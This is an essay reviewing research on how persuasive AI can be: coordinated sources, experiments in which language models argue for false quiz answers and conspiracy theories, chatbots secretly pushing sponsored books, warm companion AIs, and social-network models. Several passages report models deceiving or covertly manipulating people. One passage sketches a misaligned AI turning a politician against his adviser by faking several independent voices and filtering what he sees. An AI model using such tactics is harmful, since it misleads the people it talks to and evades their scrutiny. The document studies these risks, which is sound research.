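Suppose one person secretly controls ten news sites that report whether A or B is true, and he wants readers to be wrong. Each site is right 60% of the time. When A is true, he has all ten report A one-third of the time. The rest of the time, four report A and six report B. Each site is still right 60% of the time, as its readers expect. But a reader who believes the sites are independent and sees six report B and four report A should think B more than twice as likely as A, so he misleads her two-thirds of the time. With a single site he could push her that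 far in the wrong direction only one-third of the time, and with enough sites his success rate approaches 100%.

Levy and colleagues describe this as a worst case, since the reader never suspects coordination and the persuader has as many sources as he likes. But AI makes it much cheaper to run thousands of apparently unrelated accounts.

Stubbornness protects a listener less than it might seem to. Azrieli and Das study a listener who moves only part of the way towards the belief that the evidence supports. If she thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true and moves halfway to certainty each time she is shown conclusive proof, her belief rises to 55%, then 78%, then 89%. Repeating the proof therefore works on her, though it would be useless on a rational listener, who would be certain after the first showing. She also never rules anything out completely. If she is a judge and an investigation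 clears the defendant, the prosecutor can order another that might still persuade her, whereas a rational judge who was certain of innocence would never change her mind.

A ceiling remains in this case. Azrieli and Das show that in a version where 25% of defendants are guilty, no series of investigations could produce convictions more than 62.5% of the time. So the proof still holds under some kinds of irrationality, but failing to notice coordination can remove the ceiling altogether.

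### How real listeners update

People with firm, well-informed priors should be harder to persuade, and they often are. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), which applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's framework to AI persuaders, notes that advertising may sway inexperienced consumers but not experienced ones.

A more surprising prediction is that people on opposite sides of an issue should move in the same direction when they see the same evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise a sceptic's confidence in a claim from 20% to 27% and a believer's from 80% to 86%. The political scientist Alexander Coppock found roughly this pattern in the many survey experiments in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). On subjects such as gun control and capital punishment, groups that started on opposite sides both moved towards the message, by similar and usually small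 amounts.

Coppock's finding counts against the idea that arguing with opponents only hardens their views. It also means a typical message leaves the two sides about as far apart as before. But it doesn't show that people follow Bayes' rule, since people who moved a few points towards any message, good or bad, would produce the same pattern. And the two sides don't always move equally. In the most persuasive AI conversations, initial opponents moved more than average.

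Rational people can also come to disagree more after seeing the same evidence if they disagree about whom to trust. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) gives the example of the 2018 US Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh both testified. In polls, the share of people unsure whom to believe fell from 42% to 22%, while belief in Ford rose from 32% to 45% and belief in Kavanaugh from 26% to 33%. Afterwards, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. But the polls don't show that hearing a witness made anyone more confident of the opposite of what the witness said, because undecided people picking a side would produce the same figures.

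If trust determines how people read the evidence, a persuader might do well to build trust first. Freeborn and colleagues analysed debates on Reddit's Change My View forum, where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to earn an acknowledgement, while those that directly challenged the poster's reasoning were less likely. This is only a correlation, and the posters had volunteered to have their views challenged. But in the randomised experiments with expert persuaders, conversations built on stories or careful listening did no better than fact-based ones.

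Most studies measure belief only before and after a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 argue against whichever side of a claim each participant leaned towards. They asked participants how much they agreed with the claim after each of GPT-5's messages, then sorted 84 of the participants into two groups by how their answers had changed. The 44 people in one group ended up about 4 points from where they started. The 40 in the other moved about 44 points, mostly early on, then drifted part of the way back.

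A rational listener's belief shouldn't drift back predictably, because someone who knew that an argument would look weaker two turns later should already find it weaker. If the pattern holds up, a persuader could gain by asking for a signature or a payment while belief was at its peak, which a measurement at the end of the conversation would miss. But the samples were small, and asking people for their opinion after every message may change how they respond. A program set to sort people into two groups will always produce two groups, so this isn't good evidence that there are two kinds of listener.

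Moore and colleagues also built a simulated listener that keeps track of several related beliefs and revises them using a method based on Bayes' rule. A language model rated how human the conversations looked, giving this listener 81 out of 100, real people 80, and an ordinary language model playing the listener 65. But the Bayesian listener was barely better than the others at predicting what particular people would end up believing.

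These simulations matter for Zvi Mowshowitz's suggestion that an AI could rehearse on simulated listeners. Moore and colleagues tested five advanced language models as persuaders, along with a crude program that just repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". The program came first or second out of six when ordinary language models played the listener, but last against the Bayesian listener. An AI that rehearsed on ordinary language models might therefore learn to treat bare repetition as one of the best strategies.

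## Talking people into what is false or against their interest

People in most of the experiments so far had little reason to resist persuasion, because agreeing with a stranger about government policy does them no harm, and the stranger may well be right. Mind control would also have to work when the speaker is wrong, or when going along would hurt the listener. There are evolutionary reasons to think this is much harder.

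### Why people might be hard to fool

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and five colleagues argued in a 2010 paper that people have evolved defences against deception, which they called epistemic vigilance. They reasoned that if speakers could mislead listeners whenever it suited them, listeners would do better to ignore everyone, and speakers would then gain nothing by talking. Since people still talk and listen, listeners must filter what they hear well enough to benefit on average.

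This filtering includes judging whether the speaker knows the subject and means well, whether the message fits what the listener already believes, and whether its arguments hold up. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier adds that tiring or distracting people doesn't make them believe whatever they hear. Someone who can't evaluate an unfamiliar claim usually rejects it. On this view, influence is easiest when it benefits the listener, or at least does them no harm.

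One objection is that millions of people believe absurd things. Mercier replies that most of these beliefs do the believer little harm, and that few believers act on them. Many Americans, for example, said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring. One man went there with a rifle to free the children, but Mercier notes that another believer gave the restaurant a one-star review.

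The evolutionary argument shows only that listening to others benefits people on average, so they could still be deceived often. It also concerns the speakers whose intentions our ancestors had to judge, who were mostly people they knew and would meet again, and never chatbots.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. Like Gietelink Oldenziel, they say unpredictability limits persuasion, and they think trained people are already close to that limit.

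Mercier's theory is about listeners, so it suggests that human and AI persuaders will both struggle. Narayanan and Kapoor predict how AI persuaders will compare with human ones, and their prediction could be right even if people were easy to fool.

### Lies against truths

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested vigilance by having the same persuaders argue for true and false claims in a quiz. Each of 888 people answered ten two-choice questions, covering trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a partner who argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money whenever the quiz taker gave the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew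 that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

When the partner argued for the right answer, 88.6% of answers followed Claude's advice and 85.1% followed the human's. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. It looks as if people were about twice as receptive to the truth. But people working alone got 70% of the questions right, so most of those who "followed" good advice would have given that answer anyway. Accuracy compared with the solo group is more informative:

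| | Alone | Human partner | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |
| Persuasion rate for the right answer | – | 26% | 41% |
| Persuasion rate for the wrong answer | – | 11% | 22% |

The last two rows apply DellaVigna and Gentzkow's formula, which counts only people who weren't already going to give the answer in question. By this measure lies worked about half as well as truths. (Using the compliance figures in place of accuracy would make the difference larger.)

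Lies may have done worse only because some quiz takers already knew the answers, which is a simpler explanation than that people can tell when someone is lying to them. Suppose that 40% of quiz takers know the answer to a typical question and the rest guess. Then 70% will be right on their own, as in the experiment, and 30% will have guessed wrong. If partners can sway only the guessers, Claude persuaded about half of those who would have guessed right when it lied, and about 40% of those who would have guessed wrong when it told the truth. The human partners persuaded 26% in both cases. This model is crude, since some quiz takers were surely confident and wrong, but it suggests that an ability to detect lies didn't protect people.

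Experiments on conspiracy theories support the same conclusion. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a chatbot could talk some believers out of their theories, but the facts supported its arguments. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. A fact-checking AI rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

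| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
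| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

On average, models that were free to lie promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they debunked them. Participants thought GPT-4o gave better arguments when it promoted the theories than when it debunked them.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success at promoting theories by about 60% and hardly affected its debunking. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which it wouldn't argue for the theory. When it argued for the theory, it kept about 64% of its usual effect by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 behaved as though it had a similar rule built in. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations, and average belief fell by 14 points.

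Arguing for the truth did produce more large changes of mind. With the first model in the table, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, and 7% when it argued for the theory. Some of this difference may be an artefact of the scale, because average belief started at 55 and nobody who starts above 60 can rise by 40 points.

The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. For ethical reasons, everyone who had heard the case for a theory then talked to an AI that corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o made the case for it, then fell to 10% after the correction. Swings like that show how far one conversation can move someone with no settled view, but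 they also suggest that whoever speaks last has a large advantage.

### When agreeing costs something

Privately believing a conspiracy theory carries little risk, so by Mercier's account people have little reason to be careful about what they believe. Endorsing the theory in public puts their reputation at risk. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues had participants write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they would be to share it.

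After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points. The share rose by only about 9 points after Claude or Grok argued for it, and barely changed after Gemini did. Private belief had moved about equally in both directions. The public posts were only a mock exercise, but the result fits the idea that people check more carefully when a mistake would have consequences for them.

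Quiz takers who followed their partner to a wrong answer lost the reward for that question, so the quiz tested whether people could be persuaded to act against their own interest. It was a limited test, partly because the sums were small. The quiz takers also wanted the right answer and thought they were giving it, so they never had to choose between their partner's wishes and their own. Persuading someone to give a wrong answer that they knew would lose them money would be much closer to what Bryan Caplan meant by his ten words.

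Shopping is a more realistic setting. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a Kindle catalogue, which they could then keep. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". When a search engine put these near the top of its results, 22% of people chose one, hardly more than chance. When a chatbot had instructions to push them, 61% did. Five leading models produced similar results.

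This is a much larger effect than any of the shifts in political opinion. But the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, so choosing one wasn't clearly against anybody's interest. The chatbot also doesn't seem to have made people value their choice more. About two-thirds of people took a dollar instead of the book when offered the swap, whether or not a chatbot had promoted the book to them. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everybody took the cash. Persuasion that easily sways a choice between two similar books may have very little effect when the alternative is two dollars.

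In Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues also gave participants a bonus of up to about $3 and a chance to spend some of it on a donation to a campaign group, an investment they had just discussed, or a trial of a food supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants didn't know that. The investment was the only option on which people who talked to the AI were significantly more likely to spend money than people who had read one-sided cards. The researchers had told participants that their stake might double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, investing would return 17% on average, so the AI did best where spending the money could be a sensible choice.

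The DeepMind and bookshop results fit Mercier's theory reasonably well, but neither tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because neither included human persuaders. The quiz did, and Claude beat the human persuaders at talking people into costly mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3 in a follow-up, and it significantly outdid the same persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers. But the persuaders were untrained online workers who wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70.

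Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised about three times as much as the canvassers in the donation experiment, which is the closest thing to a contest with trained professionals. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this kind of evidence. Discussing an earlier test in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity, they point out that people often give to charity voluntarily.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, claims that events are already proving the prediction wrong. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in debates when it had personal information about them, and several suicides and an attempted assassination that followed conversations with chatbots. The people in the debates had nothing to lose by being persuaded, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI can talk people into acting against their own interest. The deaths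 are the most serious kind of harm, but they can't show how chatbots compare with trained humans, or how much the chatbot contributed when someone was already in danger.

The prediction is also imprecise. Narayanan and Kapoor aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience, so it is unclear whether it counts if AI wins because it can write five times as much without getting tired. They stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that human ability includes the use of tools, even AI tools. A fraudster who relies on a chatbot might then count as a skilled human, and it would be hard for AI ever to do better than humans. On a more natural reading, which compares an AI with a trained person working alone, the existing evidence weighs against the prediction but doesn't settle it.

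Much of this uncertainty is unavoidable. Akbulut and colleagues explain that it would be unethical to cause participants real harm, so they looked for small losses that might point to larger ones. Extrapolating from those is risky. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on almost every comparison. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which compared leading models in several simulated settings, found that the most manipulative model in one setting often wasn't the most manipulative in another. Skill at manipulating someone's one-dollar choice may therefore not carry over to decisions about their savings.

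### What puts listeners on guard

If people have defences, a warning ought to activate them. Several governments have proposed labelling text written by AI, and *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such labels make text less persuasive. In the study, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

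The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about 2 points. About 95% of those who saw the label believed it, so the small difference isn't because people missed it. But the researchers chose obscure issues on which few people had firm views, and the word "expert" may have reassured readers.

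*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites other studies in which labeling text as AI-written does affect how people judge it. In one, people rated identical arguments as less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. In another, people who thought advice came from an AI rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. So people may dislike AI writing in principle and still be persuaded by it.

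A label that says "AI" may be useless because it doesn't reveal whose interests the AI serves. How wary people are of a speaker depends on her motives as well as her competence. In the bookshop experiment, researchers warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain books, and marked those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61% of those who weren't warned. The difference could be due to chance, though the sample was too small to rule out a drop of 12 points. Together with the disclosure experiment on British policy issues, this suggests that warnings about motive probably help a little but leave most of the persuasive effect in place.

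Hiding the motive also made the chatbot less persuasive. When Salvi and colleagues told it to conceal what it was doing, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell to 41%, and the share noticing any bias fell to 15%, from 22% with the openly pushy version. An AI may therefore have to hold back to avoid suspicion, and lose a good part of its effect.

Experience made people warier than labels did. In the quiz, Claude started about 13 points more persuasive than the human partners but lost about a point with each question. By the tenth question its lead was down to about 4 points, and at that rate would have disappeared by the fourteenth. The human partners didn't become less persuasive. Nearly all of Claude's decline came on questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer.

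Liu and colleagues also looked at what happened after someone stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. From then on, these people followed Claude 61% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. The same experience with a human partner made no difference. People seem to have noticed that Claude was wrong and trusted it less afterwards, much as the theory of vigilance predicts. Claude used words like "completely" and "totally" more often than people did. This confident style may have helped it at first, but may also have made its mistakes more damaging to its credibility.

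But this defence depends on the AI being wrong often and about things the listener can check. Claude argued for the wrong answer half the time, which no sensible deceiver would do. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues that a very capable AI, unlike a salesman, would give excellent advice almost all the time. Trusting it would be in people's interest, and the danger would be that they missed the rare occasion when something was off. If an adviser has been right about your taxes, your health and your car 500 times in a row, vigilance that works as it should will lead you to believe the 501st piece of advice.

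A good record on small questions is weak evidence about large ones if the adviser can choose when to lie. So a careful listener would want independent confirmation before doing anything drastic, whatever the adviser's record. It isn't clear how many people are that careful. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were somewhat harder to persuade.

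### A lower ceiling, or a lower starting point?

Falsehood could limit a persuader in two ways. It might only make persuasion harder, so that a better persuader could compensate, as the chess engine Leela does when it starts without a rook. Or it might lower the ceiling, so that extra skill stops helping sooner than it would with a true claim.

The conspiracy experiments show no sign of a lower ceiling for falsehoods than for truths. When promoting conspiracies, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 12 points, and the three newer models that followed instructions raised it by 16 to 23. When debunking them, GPT-4o lowered belief by 13 points, and the same newer models lowered it by 17 to 25. The comparison between GPT-4o and the newer models is rough because the newer models were tested in a separate experiment with a slightly different design. In the quiz, Claude's advantage over humans was at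 least as large for lies as for truths. When listeners start out unsure and can't check what they're told, AI seems able to improve at promoting falsehoods about as fast as it improves at promoting facts.

Listeners are harder to mislead about claims they can check. On the crude model above, Claude persuaded none of the people who already knew the answer to a question, such as the capital of Australia. More skill might change that a little, but the Bayesian bound implies that listeners with good evidence of their own are hard to mislead.

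Obvious harm probably does lower the ceiling, since people with more to lose need more convincing and have more reason to check what they are told. The bookshop customers who wouldn't give up two dollars for a book they had just chosen are a small example.

A persuader can get round people's resistance to acting against their own interest by hiding the harm. A pensioner who transfers his savings to a fraudster usually thinks he is protecting them. The fraudster only has to make him believe something false, and the experiments suggest that people are much less resistant to that. The pensioner's best defence is then a way to check the story before he sends the money.

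The missing experiment would have AI and experienced salespeople try to sell the same plainly bad deal at prices from one dollar to several hundred, then refund every buyer. If the AI's advantage over the salespeople disappeared as the price rose, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the cases that matter most.

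## Friends, groups and the pull of existing ties

The pensioner can check the fraudster's story most easily by ringing his daughter. In most persuasion experiments, by contrast, participants talk to a chatbot alone, usually about a policy that nobody they know will ask them about. In ordinary life, people hold many of their opinions in common with friends, family, a church or a union. Social anchoring is the pull of these ties on what a person thinks.

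*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) separates two reasons for going along with a group. People may think the group is more likely to be right, or they may want to be accepted and avoid the consequences of standing out. A good argument can change their view of whether the group is right, but it does little about their need to be accepted. Suppose an AI convinces a farmer that his neighbours are wrong to oppose a wind farm. His vote won't decide the matter, so he gains almost nothing by speaking up, and his neighbours may stop lending him machinery at harvest.

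### A model of friends and stubbornness

Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, worked out what happens when everyone in a group keeps adjusting to everyone else. In the version of their model that *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) uses, opinions change in rounds:

$$y_i(t+1) = \theta_i\,y_i(0) + (1-\theta_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,y_j(t)$$

Here $y_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $y_i(0)$ is the opinion they started with. Their stubbornness $\theta_i$, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give that starting opinion. The weights $w_{ij}$, which add up to 1, divide the remaining weight among the people they listen to.

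Let 0 mean complete opposition to the wind farm and 1 complete support. The farmer starts at 0 and gives that initial view a weight of 0.3. He gives his friends a weight of 0.5 and gives the remaining 0.2 to a persuader who always argues for 1.

If the persuader talks only to the farmer and his friends stay at 0, he ends up at

$$0.3 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$$

Repeating the conversation changes nothing, because his friends and his own first impression pull him back each time.

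Now suppose the persuader talks to everyone in the circle, and they all start at 0 with the same weights as the farmer. After one round they are all at 0.2. In the next round the farmer's friends pull him towards 0.2 instead of 0, so he moves to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.3, as does everyone else. The circle then moves to 0.35 and settles at 0.4, twice as far as the farmer got alone.

In the last case, nobody holds on to their initial view. Friends get a weight of 0.8 and the persuader still gets 0.2. The circle's view moves to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, passes 0.9 in the eleventh round and approaches 1.

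The persuader is equally convincing in all three cases, but the result ranges from 0.2 to 1 depending on how many people the persuader reaches and how stubborn they are. A persuader with a tenth of the weight would also bring the last circle to 1, though it would take 114 rounds to pass 0.9.

Eloquence can earn a persuader more weight, up to a limit. If a better speaker took another 0.2 from the farmer's friends, the farmer would reach 0.4, even if no one else heard the speech. But even a speaker who took all of the friends' weight could only move him to 0.7, as long as he kept 0.3 on his initial view. To move him further, the speaker would have to weaken his attachment to that view, and that attachment is fixed in the model.

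More contact doesn't usually end disagreement either. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) explains that lasting disagreement in its model usually comes from stubbornness rather than too little contact, and cites evidence that real groups are similar.

The model is also hard to believe for large requests. Friedkin and Johnsen show that when one person listens to a source whose opinion never changes, the listener's opinion moves by a constant fraction of the initial gap between them, so a persuader who asked for twice as much change would get twice as much.

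### One ally against a majority

The most famous evidence for social pressure comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes putting 123 college students, one at a time, into groups whose other members were secretly working for him. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer. Without pressure, people make mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time. These students went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

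Asch then varied the group:

| What the student faced | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| One opponent | 3.6% |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
| Fifteen opponents | 31.2% |
| A majority, plus one ally who gave the right answer | About a quarter of the usual rate |
| A majority, plus one dissenter who was even more wrong | 9% |

A weighted average can't easily explain the effect of the ally. If seven people's opinions count equally and one of them changes sides, the pull of the group should fall by about a seventh. It fell by three-quarters, so unanimity itself seems to add to the pull.

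The effect of a single ally can help or hurt a persuader. If the farmer already has private doubts, an AI that agrees with him might be the one ally he needs. But a persuader who surrounds someone with false voices has to keep every honest friend out of the conversation. In Asch's experiments, fifteen opponents swayed people no more than three did. That is a little reassuring, given the proof by Levy and colleagues that enough coordinated sources can make a reader believe almost anything. But Asch's opponents were visibly one group, and a thousand seemingly unrelated accounts might work better.

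Losing an ally mattered more when the ally changed sides than when the ally left. In one version, the ally gave right answers for six rounds and then joined the majority, and the students' errors jumped to about the level of people who never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left for an appointment instead. So converting someone's only supporter may weaken their resistance more than separating the two, although cults often cut members off from outside ties.

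Asch measured what people said in public, which isn't always what they believed. Some students told him they had gone along to avoid spoiling his results, while others had quickly decided they must be wrong. They also lost nothing by answering wrongly. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people and got an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid participants for correct answers. For political statements, the conformity rate was 38%.

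In *The Limits of Conformity*, Franzen and Wöhner recruited 201 members of the public in Bern and found that they conformed almost as much as students do. They conformed more when the rest of the group were well dressed and had prestigious jobs, and less when the statements were extreme. The last result is evidence against the model's rule that a persuader who asks for more gets more.

Conformity also depends on which group the majority belongs to. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a 1990 version of Asch's experiment in which public conformity was 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and 8% when it belonged to another.

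### Converts usually know someone

Converting to a religion is a much bigger change than giving a wrong answer about a line. In the early 1960s the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark watched the first American followers of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon look for converts in California. In their 1965 paper they concluded that people who joined had usually formed close friendships with members first, and had few outside ties strong enough to hold them back. Stark later recalled that others had found the doctrines interesting but never joined, and that their close friends or relatives disapproved.

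Stark and William Bainbridge published a comparison in 1980 using records from a Mormon mission. About one contact in a thousand led to a conversion when missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, compared with about half when they met someone at the home of that person's Mormon friend or relative.

This ratio of 500 to one must greatly exaggerate the effect of friendship, because Mormons choose which friends to invite, and people who agree to meet missionaries in a friend's living room are mostly interested already. No randomized experiment has tested the effect of having Mormon friends.

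David Snow and Cynthia Phillips tested Lofland and Stark's theory in 1980 on American converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement, and found support for only part of it. Friendships with members and intensive contact again seemed important, but converts didn't need to have weak ties to outsiders. Other research from the same period found that the Hare Krishna movement recruited many of its members from strangers in public places, so friendship isn't the only route into a new religion.

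These cases count against the idea that a sufficiently good speaker could convert almost anyone in one conversation. The missionaries had the same message and training at the door and in the living room, so at least some of the difference in their results must come from who else was present.

### Messages from friends

Experiments on voting avoid most of the selection problem. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote, with photographs of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Around 600,000 others saw the reminder without the photographs, and a similar number saw nothing. In a 2012 paper, Robert Bond and colleagues used public voting records to compare turnout across the groups. The reminder with photographs raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the plain reminder had no detectable effect.

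These messages came from a company, not from friends, and showed people evidence of what their friends were doing. A machine can therefore make use of social ties without having any of its own. But the effect on each person was tiny.

A text from a friend may raise turnout more than a text from a campaign. Aaron Schein and colleagues (2021) studied an app that helped people text their friends before the 2018 midterm elections, and estimated that a text raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points. Campaign texts to strangers typically add about a point or less. The 95% interval for the friends' texts ran from 1.2 to 15.3 points, so their true advantage could be small.

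In both experiments, people were asked to do something most of them already approved of. Getting a friend to vote is much easier than getting them to change parties.

### When the persuader becomes a friend

Social anchoring protects people from a persuader only while they see the persuader as an outsider. In the model, the farmer gives the persuader a weight of 0.2 for this reason. If he talked to an AI every evening for a year, he might come to count it as a friend, and the social influence that used to keep his views in place would then help the AI change them.

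Many people already turn to AI for company or emotional support. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, and a third had done so in the previous year. They then had these people talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity directly to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal.

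People who used the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also saw the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points, and believed more strongly that AI really is conscious, by 5 points. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no such difference in belief a month later.

This is some evidence that a relationship can change people's beliefs without anyone setting out to argue for the change. But the belief was about AI itself, and the warm versions expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, which is a kind of argument. We can't tell from this result whether someone fond of an AI would also follow its advice on other subjects, such as wind farms.

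Moderately warm versions produced more attachment than the warmest one. Warm versions started out 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but their lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session as the novelty wore off. Over the weeks, people felt less understood, even as they became sadder about saying goodbye.

Giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations mostly made no difference. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found something similar when 992 people discussed relationship problems with an AI every day for five days. Feelings of closeness depended more on repeated contact than on whether the AI had any information about the person. If that holds over longer periods, an AI may be able to become important to someone without having much information about them.

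The closest test of whether familiarity leads to persuasion showed almost no effect. Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 Americans an AI assistant for four weeks of ordinary use, and average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. For the next eight weeks, some people's assistants quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. These people's opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as far as a single open argument from an unfamiliar chatbot moved other participants.

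People who had trusted the assistant beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the rest by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who received the hints were also more likely to think the assistant was biased and less inclined to keep using it.

This doesn't rule out persuasion through AI friendship. The assistant was a tool for planning trips and looking things up, and it brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. A companion that someone loved, and that openly told them what it thought, might be far more persuasive. An experiment could test this by assigning people to a warm or a cold AI for several months, then having both make the same open argument about something unrelated.

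In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians discussed one topic with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each session, they reported how far they thought their opinions had changed. Everyone talked to an AI, though, so the data can't show how opinions would have drifted without one.

### When the persuader talks to everyone around you

An AI could also leave friendships as they are and persuade the friends. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that wants a politician to distrust a longtime adviser. The AI raises the concern itself. Then the chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent a lot, a think tank publishes a report criticizing his advice, and the politician gets angry emails from constituents. The same AI is behind all of this, but to the politician, several people seem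 to have reached the same conclusion independently.

In the model, this is the step from 0.2 to 0.4, and it doesn't require the AI to be more eloquent. It also avoids the weak influence of outsiders, because the chief of staff is a human colleague the politician already trusts.

Experiments have tested a simpler version, in which the extra voices are openly artificial. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people into group chats with three AI agents. On factual questions, opinions changed fastest and most when all three agents disagreed with the person. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The clearest results were for how far opinions moved in either direction, so they include people who moved away from the agents. Some participants held more firmly to their own views when the agents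 sounded scripted or coordinated.

Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, added a second AI that listened to the persuader alongside the human participant. People changed their attitudes more when they saw this AI being persuaded, and most when they had also chatted with it beforehand. They changed less when it resisted.

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they believed was AI, but this reluctance shrank in groups with more AI agents. People surrounded by AI may therefore become less wary of it.

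Persuading a whole circle of friends is hard if one dissenter is enough to break the group's influence, as in Asch's experiments. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of persuading each of ten friends. If the chances were independent, it would win over all ten only about 11% of the time. They wouldn't be independent, since each friend it persuaded would add to the pressure on the rest. But the adviser in the story has good reason to defend himself, and the politician has known him for years. The essay's reply is that the AI may decide which messages the politician sees, and that one objection may not count for much against so many apparent confirmations. However, the AI would find it much harder to filter out an adviser who can still walk into the politician's office than one who can only send an email.

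## Limited attention and the fading of effects

However persuasive it is, an AI trying to win over everyone around a politician has to get each of them to talk to it, and may have to persuade them again if they forget its message before acting on it. Most experiments avoid the problem of getting people's attention by paying them to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that conversations like theirs, which typically lasted 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

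### Reach, effect and retention

A rough formula for how far a persuader moves a whole population is

$$\text{average shift} = \text{share reached} \times \text{effect per conversation} \times \text{share retained}$$

The share reached includes only people who actually pay attention. In the contest with expert persuaders, AI moved people by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained after a median of ten months. If 5% of a population had one such conversation, the average shift ten months later would be

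$$0.05 \times 12.9 \times \frac{1.9}{12.9} \approx 0.1 \text{ points}$$

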